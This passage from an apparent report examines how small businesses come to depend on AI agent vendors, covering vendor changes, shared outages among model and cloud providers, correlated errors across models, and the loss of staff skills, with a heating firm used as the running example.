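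Spot checks may not quickly reveal that a vendor has changed the model. If the new model handles 2 percent of bookings differently, a manager who checks 20 of them has a two-in-three chance of missing the change (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). For a 95 percent chance of catching it, the manager would have to check about 150, which is nearly four days of enquiries at 40 a day. Vendors do make changes this large. Lindy, for example, reportedly switched entirely from Claude to DeepSeek.

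**Prices and limits.** A customer with high switching costs may have to accept a price rise, for example when the vendor changes owner. The fees that the Bench customer described would have made her pay again for work she had already bought. Employer.com's decision to shed unprofitable accounts also suggests that a customer with an unusually low old price can be at risk of being dropped. In its terms of service, Bench also reserved the right to alter or remove parts of the service without notice or consent.

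New usage limits can do more harm than a higher price. An agent that answers 40 emails a day handles 840 in a month of 21 working days. If a vendor cut the monthly allowance to 600, the agent would use it up after 15 days. If the vendor charged $0.79 for each of the other 240, which is Jobber's rate for extra conversations on its phone agent, the firm would owe about $190 and could probably afford it. If the vendor instead stopped the agent until the next month, the firm would have to answer six days of emails by hand.

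**Suspended accounts.** A suspension may come without notice. It affects one customer while the service works normally for everybody else, so no buyer steps in to restore access and no competitor offers a discount. The owner can fix an expired card in minutes, but a dispute over whether the firm broke the vendor's rules must wait for someone at the vendor to review it. Regaining access can also depend on who controls the account. At Bench, only the primary account owner could consent to the transfer that unlocked the records. If a former manager had opened the heating firm's account, the current one could have had the right password for the bank and the calendar but been unable to get the invoices.

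### Whether a large vendor is safer

Buying only from large companies would reduce the risk of a closure like Bench's or Botkeeper's, because a large, profitable company can pay its bills through a bad year. It can also afford to close a product with less disruption to customers. When GitHub closed Spark, for example, it let the apps that users had already deployed continue to run.

Large companies still drop products. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, OpenAI shut its video service Sora in March 2026, ended its Atlas browser after less than a year, and folded Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on websites, into ChatGPT. Operator's users kept much of what it did, so absorption is milder than closure, but anyone who had built a routine around Operator would have had to adapt that routine.

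Large and small vendors close products for different reasons. An agent product with 20,000 customers who each pay $100 a month would bring in $24 million a year. That may be a start-up's whole business, and the start-up will keep the product running for as long as it has cash. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.024 percent of revenue, and the company might prefer to move the engineers to something else. Large companies can also put small ones out of business. Relay closed after OpenAI and Google built similar functions into their own products, according to InternetUA, and an accounting technology executive told CFO Brew that small vendors are vulnerable when a larger competitor could easily add what they do.

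Larger vendors do not necessarily give longer notice. Relay, a start-up, gave paying customers 60 days, while GitHub gave Spark users 27 days to export their code. Profitability may be a better sign that a product will last than the vendor's size or funding. Cassidy Williams, a software engineer, reached that view after several products closed in autumn 2026. *Why are all the indie-friendly products dying at the same time?* (Williams, 2026) includes profitable tools that never needed venture capital among the survivors. This is one person's impression, and small private vendors seldom publish the accounts a customer would need to check their profitability.

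A large vendor is also less likely to make an exception for a small customer. If the heating firm asked for two more weeks to finish moving, a vendor with millions of users would probably refer it to the published deadline.

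## Concentration: many businesses relying on the same few providers

When Bench closed, its rivals stayed open, so its customers could look for another bookkeeper. They would have had no one to switch to if the same failure had stopped the rivals too, which can happen when many vendors depend on the same few companies for their models and computers.

### Three forms of concentration

| Form | Example | What one failure stops |
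|---|---|---|
| Function concentration | The heating firm gives one vendor its enquiries, scheduling, invoicing and bookkeeping | Four jobs at one firm |
| Market concentration | 20,000 firms buy their booking agent from the same vendor | One job at 20,000 firms |
| Hidden concentration | Two vendors' booking agents run on the same model or cloud | The main product and its backup |

The owner chooses function concentration and can see it on the monthly bill. Its main risk is that several jobs stop at once and the office manager can cover only one of them.

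When many businesses rely on the same provider, less help is available to each of them if that provider fails. If only the heating firm's agent fails, a local telephone-answering service can probably take its calls that afternoon, but it can't take calls for 300 local firms that lose their agents at the same time.

Hidden concentration is the most dangerous of these for a firm that thinks it has a backup. Suppose the owner sets up a second booking agent from a different vendor for $50 a month. One morning the first agent stops because its model provider's servers are returning errors. The owner turns on the second agent, but it relies on the same servers and fails too. The second agent still protects the firm if the first vendor goes bankrupt or suspends the firm's account, but not if the model provider fails.

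An owner would struggle to find out in advance that their business relies on the same provider as many others. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, mapped the companies involved in supplying AI and concluded that these supply chains lack the redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. They also note that customers often have little view of what happens upstream, though large business customers can sometimes influence the suppliers there. A firm of nine people has neither the view nor the influence.

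A vendor could protect its customers by switching to another model provider when the first one fails, but careless switching creates other problems. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several model providers, describes "retry storms", in which programs keep repeating failed requests and the repeats cause further failures. It also describes the most dangerous faults as mostly silent, because the server reports success while returning corrupted content. For the heating firm, an invoice with a missing line could be worse than an error message, since nobody would know to step in.

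### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several systems meant to back each other up. Even a few such failures greatly increase the time that a service and its backup are down together.

Suppose two services are each down 0.5 percent of the time, or 10 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 2,000 = 0.05 hours, or 3 minutes. Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. Both are then down for that one hour, and their other nine hours each of downtime overlap by chance for another 2.4 minutes. The total is about 62 minutes, about 20 times as long.

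If *q* is the fraction of time each service is down, *β* the share of that downtime with a common cause, and *H* the hours in the year, the calculation is:

Hours both are down = *H* × [*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²]

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both services down in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes |
| 1 percent | 9 minutes |
| 10 percent | 62 minutes |
| 50 percent | 5 hours |
| All of it | 10 hours |

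Each service is down for 10 hours in every row, and its vendor can truthfully advertise 99.5 percent availability. An owner therefore can't tell how good a backup is by comparing two vendors' availability figures.

A less reliable backup can be the better one if it fails independently of the first service. Suppose it is down for 2 percent of the year, four times as much as the first. Both would be down together for about 12 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.02 × 2,000 hours = 0.2 hours), compared with 62 minutes for the more reliable backup that shares a tenth of its downtime with the first.

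Real AI services can be down for longer than this example assumes. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for developers was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Two independent services with that record would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes in 2,000 hours. If a tenth of their downtime had a common cause, that would rise to about two hours.

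The size of that shared fraction is the most important unknown here, and outage studies give only indirect evidence about it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four types: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the software that runs the model. Competing products are most likely to share infrastructure, so the Microsoft result makes shared causes of failure more plausible, but a count of causes doesn't show how often two competing services fail in the same hour.

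### How concentrated the providers are

In Ramp's June 2026 figures, 41 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5 percent paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had risen by 2.5 percentage points since the previous release, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. Some businesses may pay both companies and count in both shares, so adding the two doesn't give the share that pays at least one.

Ramp sees only its own customers' payments, so its sample leaves out firms that pay for AI another way or use only free versions. These omissions probably matter a lot for small firms. In Chase's card data, a far smaller share of small businesses paid for any AI tool, so Ramp's customers seem much more likely to pay for AI.

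Like JPMorganChase's payment records, Ramp's figures miss AI included in other software. They therefore show which companies businesses pay, but not which companies' failure would stop their work. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agent products is better evidence of that dependence, and most of those products relied mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. However, the four leading American companies' closed models lost more than half their share of OpenRouter's traffic in the first half of 2026. Vendors on that marketplace, at least, are spreading their work over more models.

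Cloud computing is also concentrated. According to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of that. These shares give a rough idea of how often a backup would run on the same cloud as the product it backs up. If an owner picked two products at random, and each had a 30 percent chance of running on AWS and a 30 percent chance of running on Microsoft's cloud, there would be an 18 percent chance that both ran on AWS or both ran on Microsoft's cloud (0.3² + 0.3²). With shares of 40 percent, the chance would be 32 percent.

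Products on different clouds can still share a model provider, which raises the risk. Suppose a quarter of product pairs share a cloud and, independently, a third share a model provider. Half of all pairs would then share at least one of the two (1 − ¾ × ⅔ = ½). The true proportion could be higher or lower, because shares of spending can differ from shares of products and because companies choose models and clouds together.

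The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud services market for almost two years. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that customers had trouble leaving because of technical incompatibilities and egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports the CMA's finding that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch.

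The CMA's investigators recommended that it use new legal powers to consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for their conduct. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and interoperability, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. It also announced a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, to start in May, but did not announce one into either company's cloud services.

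Lawyers interpreted the decision differently. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes expected it to raise doubts about whether the CMA was using its powers enough. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, Steptoe considered it consistent with the CMA's recent preference for negotiated outcomes and pointed out that no single company has a monopoly in cloud services.

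The investigation was about competition, so its findings are more relevant to prices and switching than to outages. Lower egress fees could still help, because they make it cheaper for a vendor to keep a working copy of its product on a second cloud. The heating firm would benefit only if its own vendor kept one.

### When a shared layer fails

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 shows how a fault can reach firms that have never bought anything from Amazon. According to Amazon, it began in the automated system that maintains internet address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Two parts of that system interfered with each other and left the address record for the Northern Virginia region empty, so programs could no longer find the database even though it was still there.

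Amazon restored the record within about three hours, but the backlog caused further failures, including in the service that starts new virtual computers. AWS took about 15 hours in all to return to normal. On the US east coast, the disruption lasted from before 3 a.m. until about 6 p.m. on a Monday, covering a whole working day.

The services affected included Venmo, which some sole traders use to take customer payments, and the AI search service Perplexity. Amazon's account lists the AWS services that failed, but not what small firms lost. The heating firm's waiting times roughly indicate the harm if its agent had run from that region. Enquiries could wait only a few hours, so the firm would have lost some customers unless the owner answered the phone. Scheduling would have been back just in time for Tuesday's jobs, and invoicing could have waited until the end of the week.

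Two products on AWS would not necessarily have failed together, because the fault was in one region. A product that ran entirely from Oregon could have continued working. Products that share a cloud company therefore have some risk of failing together, but the risk is much higher if they also share a region.

A fault in a shared network can also cut many businesses off from an AI provider at once. In November 2025, a badly set-up database query crashed a system that Cloudflare uses to limit bot traffic, according to Lawler's *Cloudflare explains Tuesday's outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, so large parts of the internet were unavailable for a few hours. OpenAI's customers lost access to ChatGPT even though the fault was not in OpenAI's model.

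### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within the same four hours. Outages at one AI company are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines times from the companies' status pages, as reported by several news outlets.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
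|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m., after a first fix at 8:17 | A routing error |

The failure at Anthropic affected Claude Cowork, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude for Small Business is an add-on to that program, so owners on the US east coast could have lost it from 9:23 a.m. until just after noon. The companies reported higher error rates, but some requests still got through. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, Schoon (2026) noted at 8:49 that most Claude models had recovered, except for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

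Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's service history, so the evidence for a fourth outage is weak. The article also reported that Microsoft's cloud, AWS and Cloudflare had not announced any major incident at the time.

How much a backup would have helped depended on which one the firm had. Claude had problems for 173 minutes. ChatGPT worked normally for the first 80 of those, and may have worked for up to 139, depending on when its second round of errors began. Grok would have helped for only seven minutes before it also failed.

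Claude and Grok may be linked, because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. The two services failed within seven minutes of each other. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised after the outage to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them.

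This suggests a link, but none of the companies has confirmed one. The services may not use the same buildings. SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1 after running into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If the services don't share a building, a fault that stopped both might have been in something the sites share, such as power or a network connection. Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' computers, so losing the Memphis computers would not alone explain a complete outage, though it could explain higher error rates.

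OpenAI's routing error looks more like a separate fault, since it began more than an hour later. People who couldn't reach Claude or Grok may also have turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention this, but extra traffic can expose a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* concluded that the companies' explanations didn't settle whether the outages had a common cause.

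All three services were in trouble together for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17, which would be an unlikely coincidence. If they failed independently and each was down 0.95 percent of the time, as Anthropic's developer service was in the spring, all three would be down together for about 27 seconds a year (0.0095³ × 8,760 hours). At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take about 75 years to accumulate. If each were down 2 percent of the time, it would take about eight years.

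In an earlier case, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had problems on the same morning in June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Two such mornings in little more than two years suggest that outages at different AI companies are not fully independent. Their outages could coincide even if the companies don't share a building, for example because they all face heavy demand on weekday mornings in the United States and engineers tend to make changes during working hours.

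The rental agreement creates another dependency, whatever caused the outage. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end it with 90 days' notice. The heating firm has no contract with either company, because it buys from a vendor that buys from Anthropic. If the agreement ended, the firm's first sign of trouble might be a slower agent or a lower usage limit.

### Shared mistakes

Firms that use the same model can also make the same mistakes. These mistakes are harder to notice than an outage and can affect thousands of ledgers before anybody finds them.

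Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 5 percent chance of misclassifying a new kind of tax credit. If 1,000 bookkeepers decide independently, the number of firms that get it wrong will average 50 and usually fall between 36 and 64. If all the firms rely on one model that makes the same choice every time, there is a 95 percent chance that none gets it wrong and a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 50, but if the model is wrong, 1,000 owners need an accountant in the same month.

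A shared error is also easier to correct once someone finds it. The vendor can fix it in one place and search every customer's records for the affected entries, whereas 50 unrelated mistakes by 50 bookkeepers have to be found one at a time.

Using a different model would help less than an owner might expect, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

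Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often. They also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and design. An owner who chooses the two best models may therefore get less variety than one who chooses two mediocre ones.

This makes it less useful to have one model check another's work. Suppose the bookkeeping agent and a second model both misclassify the same six transactions, and each transaction has three plausible wrong accounts. If they chose among those at random, they would agree on about two of the six, and their disagreement would flag the other four for the office manager. At the 60 percent rate, they would agree on three or four, and those errors would go into the ledger as double-checked. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used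 one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even stronger pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). On this measure, two models that answered "50 percent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The models are also old, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

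Both studies' findings depend on what counts as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the baseline and the choice of models and questions. Kim and colleagues' figure of 33 percent assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely, which is rarely true. A $40 receipt from a hardware shop could be for tools or for a customer's parts, and a human bookkeeper might well pick the same wrong account as the model. For the heating firm, the relevant comparison is with the bookkeepers it could hire, but neither study tested bookkeeping.

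Shared errors can also undermine the checks customers rely on. A homeowner who asks three heating firms for quotes expects a mistake by one to stand out. If all three firms use the same model, and it misreads the boiler's size from a photo, all three quotes will contain the same mistake and comparing them won't reveal it.

The nearest evidence is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20 percent reflects sound judgements as well as shared mistakes.

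### Lower risk for each firm, higher risk for all

Relying on a large provider can still be a good choice for an individual firm. A large cloud company has spare machines, backup power and engineers on duty all night. A nine-person firm that keeps its records on a computer in the back office may have none of these, and if the disk fails on a Friday, it may wait until Monday for someone to replace it.

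Suppose that 1,000 small firms each run their own server, and that each server is down for 20 working hours a year at unrelated times. The firms lose 20,000 hours a year in total, with only about ten down at any moment. If they all move to one cloud that is down for four hours a year, the total falls to 4,000 hours, but all 1,000 firms are down at once.

If an hour of lost work does the same harm whenever it happens, moving to the cloud reduces total harm by 80 percent. Concentration does more harm overall only if an hour lost in a joint outage is more than five times as harmful as an hour lost alone. That seems unlikely for most routine office work, since few people suffer if 1,000 firms send their invoices four hours late.

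Urgent work is different because a shared outage leaves customers without alternatives. If only one heating firm's agent fails, that firm loses the job, but a household without heat can call another company and get its boiler repaired that day. If every heating firm in town uses the same agent, none has a backup, and the agent fails, the household can't reach any of them and spends the night without heat. Each firm may still lose less business than if it alone had been unreachable, because no competitor could take the job.

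The extra harm from failing together therefore falls largely on customers, and on staff or suppliers waiting for money from several affected firms at once, none of whom chose the provider. The provider loses some fees and reputation, but its losses need not match the harm to those people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan with the same structure. Each decision-maker can do best by adopting the same scoring system as everybody else, even though the group would do better if each member relied on independent, less consistent judgement.

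Financial regulators have studied this problem because they are responsible for the whole system as well as for individual banks. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, listed reliance on outside suppliers and concentration among them as one of the main ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. It also warned that institutions using similar models might behave alike and amplify market swings. The case for similar supervision of heating firms' software is much weaker, because those firms mostly don't owe each other money the way banks do, and it is these debts that let one bank's failure bring down others.

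An owner who considers only the firm's own risk will usually choose the large provider, and one small firm's choice hardly changes the chance of a joint outage. But the owner has a selfish reason to prepare for one. If every other heating firm in town has stopped answering, the firm that can still take bookings, even in a paper diary, will get most of the calls.

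## Loss of in-house competence

Whoever takes the heating firm's bookings in a paper diary has to know how long each repair takes, which technician can do it and which customers can't wait. The office manager knew all this before the firm bought its agent. After the agent has made the bookings for two years, the firm may have nobody who can fill in the diary properly.

### Doing, checking and knowing why

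Competence at a task has three parts, and the firm needs each of them in a different situation.

| Part | Example at the heating firm | When the firm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Matching a bank deposit to an invoice by hand | The agent stops |
| Checking the result | Noticing that the agent matched the deposit to the wrong invoice | The agent keeps working but makes a mistake |
| Knowing why | Explaining that the deposit is smaller than the invoice because the card processor took a fee | A rule, a price or a vendor changes |

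A person can have one part of the competence without the others. A new employee with a checklist can book repairs without knowing why the firm never sends a trainee to a boiler in an attic. The owner may spot a wrong price at a glance but not know how to send an invoice.

Agents usually do the task and leave a person to check it. This works only if people can keep the ability to check work they no longer do.

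### Losing a skill and never having it

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, from "never-skilling", in which they never learn it. The heating firm's office manager is at risk of deskilling. Never-skilling is a risk at firms that have an agent answering the phone from the day they open, and it may become common because new firms now start paying for AI much earlier than they used to.

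An established firm can also lose its in-house competence in a day. If the office manager resigns and the replacement has only ever supervised agents, the firm loses skills that the manager might have taken years to forget.

People who never learned a skill may not know that a step is missing, whereas those who have lost the skill still know that it exists and roughly what a correct result looks like. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary on the whole economy, argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI, and that the gains may not outlast them. A firm of nine people may have only one such expert.

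### The argument in four premises

The claim that lost competence makes an agent a single point of dependency has four premises:

1. Once an agent does a task, people in the firm stop practising it.
2. A skill that people don't practise fades, or never forms.
3. The firm needs the skill when the agent stops or makes a mistake.
4. The firm cannot buy the skill back in time.

If the fourth is false, the firm has lost something it may miss, but it can still recover before serious harm is done.

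### An accounting firm that dropped its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed case, a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 staff that it calls AccComp. The firm's work included accounting for fixed assets, things a company keeps for years, such as vans and machinery.

A company spreads the cost of a van over several years in its accounts, but tax rules may let it deduct different amounts. Suppose a €30,000 van loses €6,000 of value in the first year's accounts, while the company deducts €7,500 on its tax return. An accountant has to record the €1,500 difference and track it until the accounts and tax records agree. If nobody does, the mismatch can build up for years and become very hard to trace.

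In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this. The accountants entered each asset's price and the method for spreading its cost, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It was very reliable, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed. "You could trust the software to do things right," said Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the company.

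AccComp did take precautions. It made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One often stopped listening during the internal training, and another answered the tax office's questions by pasting in text from the program. Managers never tested what the accountants knew, since nothing was going wrong.

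In 2015 AccComp moved to a single accounting system, which had no specialised functions for fixed assets. The accountant responsible for training left soon afterwards. The others had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do the work. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the old program had recorded them automatically. "We kind of didn't even know," said Amy, one of the accountants. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the errors and corrected the tax reports.

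Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered this by accident in November 2016, when three experienced accountants at AccComp mentioned during interviews about automation that they were struggling. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms.

The case includes both deskilling and never-skilling. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same company, describes one accountant who had lost the skill and another who had never done the work without the program. That paper reports that AccComp used the program for more than a decade, but the later one reports seven years.

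Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of competence as a self-reinforcing process. People can make a difficult task easier by practising for years or, immediately, by handing it to software. If the software is reliable, they stop paying attention to how it works and gradually lose the skill. The task then looks even harder without the software, so they rely on it more. A similar loop affects managers, who see more work getting done and no mistakes, and so have no reason to insist on training.

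On this account, reliable software damages skills more than unreliable software does. An office manager has to keep checking bookings if the agent gets one wrong every week, but has little reason to after a year without a mistake.

The accountants relearned the work by studying old client records in the discontinued program and using spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. They also read its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and required outside training. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. The accounting manager disliked the decision to drop the program but told the researchers that it might be "a good return to the roots".

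The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody tested their skills before or after, so the researchers can't say when the skills were lost. The work was also harder than most small firms' bookkeeping. An outside accountant could probably sort out the tax treatment of the heating firm's few vans in a day. But the firm has no other departments to ask and no training budget.

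The case supports the first three premises better than the fourth. AccComp's accountants needed about two years to recover the skill, but AccComp avoided penalties because it could hire people who still had it.

### Whether people stop practising

Whether people still practise their skills when they use AI depends on what they ask it to do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

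The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a bad sign for anyone who plans to delegate a task and only check the results.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Four programmers who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, nearly as high as the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

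In Shen and Tamkin's study, four participants delegated everything to a chat assistant. Using an agent that runs on a schedule is closest to what those four did. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because the user doesn't have to think of a question.

The amount of practice left also depends on how often the task comes up. If the heating firm's agent answers 38 of the day's 40 emails and passes on the two hardest, the office manager still handles about ten a week. The books need reconciling once a month, so if the agent does all of it, the manager gets no practice in a year. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) suggest that workers are especially likely to lose their least-used skills without noticing.

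### Whether unused skill fades

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared only the colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study's design can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the season.

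A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
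| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from before the AI period to after it. But the statistical uncertainty is wide enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by about five percentage points, almost as much as in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off once people go back to working alone. If so, a sudden outage would come at the worst time for the heating firm's office manager, who would still be used to relying on the agent. After a permanent closure, the manager would have time to readjust, although the first days could go badly.

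Evidence of never-skilling is stronger because researchers can assign AI at random and test everyone afterwards. Riva and colleagues summarise a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in maths practice than those without it, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss.

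Across the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026), 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems. Those who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who never had one. In a reading experiment with 168 people, the former AI users solved 76 percent of the last three problems, compared with 89 percent for the others. People don't lose the ability to read in ten minutes, so part of the drop probably reflects annoyance or lost momentum.

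Other trials found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests without it, a gain that would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. They were still ahead a week later, when the gains were larger for those who had used AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them.

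At the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a memo, some with AI and some without. All of them then answered questions and applied the material to a case without AI. The students who had used AI wrote memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI did not hurt their reasoning on the later tasks.

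The closest match to the heating firm's enquiries is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) study of 5,172 customer-support staff. With an AI assistant suggesting replies, the staff resolved 15 percent more issues an hour. They kept part of that gain when the system went down, so they had learned from the suggestions. But they had taken part in every conversation, whereas an office manager whose agent answers customers directly would not see the suggestions and so could not learn from them.

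Shen and Tamkin describe two less encouraging results. In one, generative AI improved people's social media posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote without it. In the other, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it, which led the researchers to call AI an "exoskeleton". In both, people seem to have returned to their old level. That would leave a firm no worse off during an outage than before it had the agent, unless the firm had taken on work that only the agent could do.

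The longest trial, by Autor and colleagues, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months. Lawyers chosen at random had an AI drafting tool, and raters scored the work without knowing who had used it, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. At the end, all the lawyers corrected a draft without AI, which directly tested their ability to check work. Those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, the newsletter The Signal reported. Senior lawyers accounted for most of this advantage. Junior lawyers had gained more while using the tool, but on this final task they did no better on average, and their results varied more, with more good work and more poor work.

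This suggests that experience protects the ability to check an agent's work. Reviewing that work may even sharpen a long-serving office manager's skills, while a new manager's skills could improve or decline. But three months is short compared with AccComp's seven years.

None of these studies took place in a small firm's office. The table shows where each kind of evidence comes closest.

| People studied | Nearest job at the heating firm | Main difference |
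|---|---|---|
| Customer-support staff | Answering enquiries | They took part in every conversation |
| Patent lawyers | Checking the agent's invoices and ledger entries | Much longer training; AI helped with drafts and did not act alone |
| AccComp's accountants | Month-end books | Harder rules and a far larger company |
| Programmers | Learning the accounts with an agent from the first day | One session of 35 minutes |
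| High-school students | The same | Teenagers with an exam to pass |
| Endoscopists | Spotting one wrong entry in a long list | A visual skill, and AI built for that single purpose |

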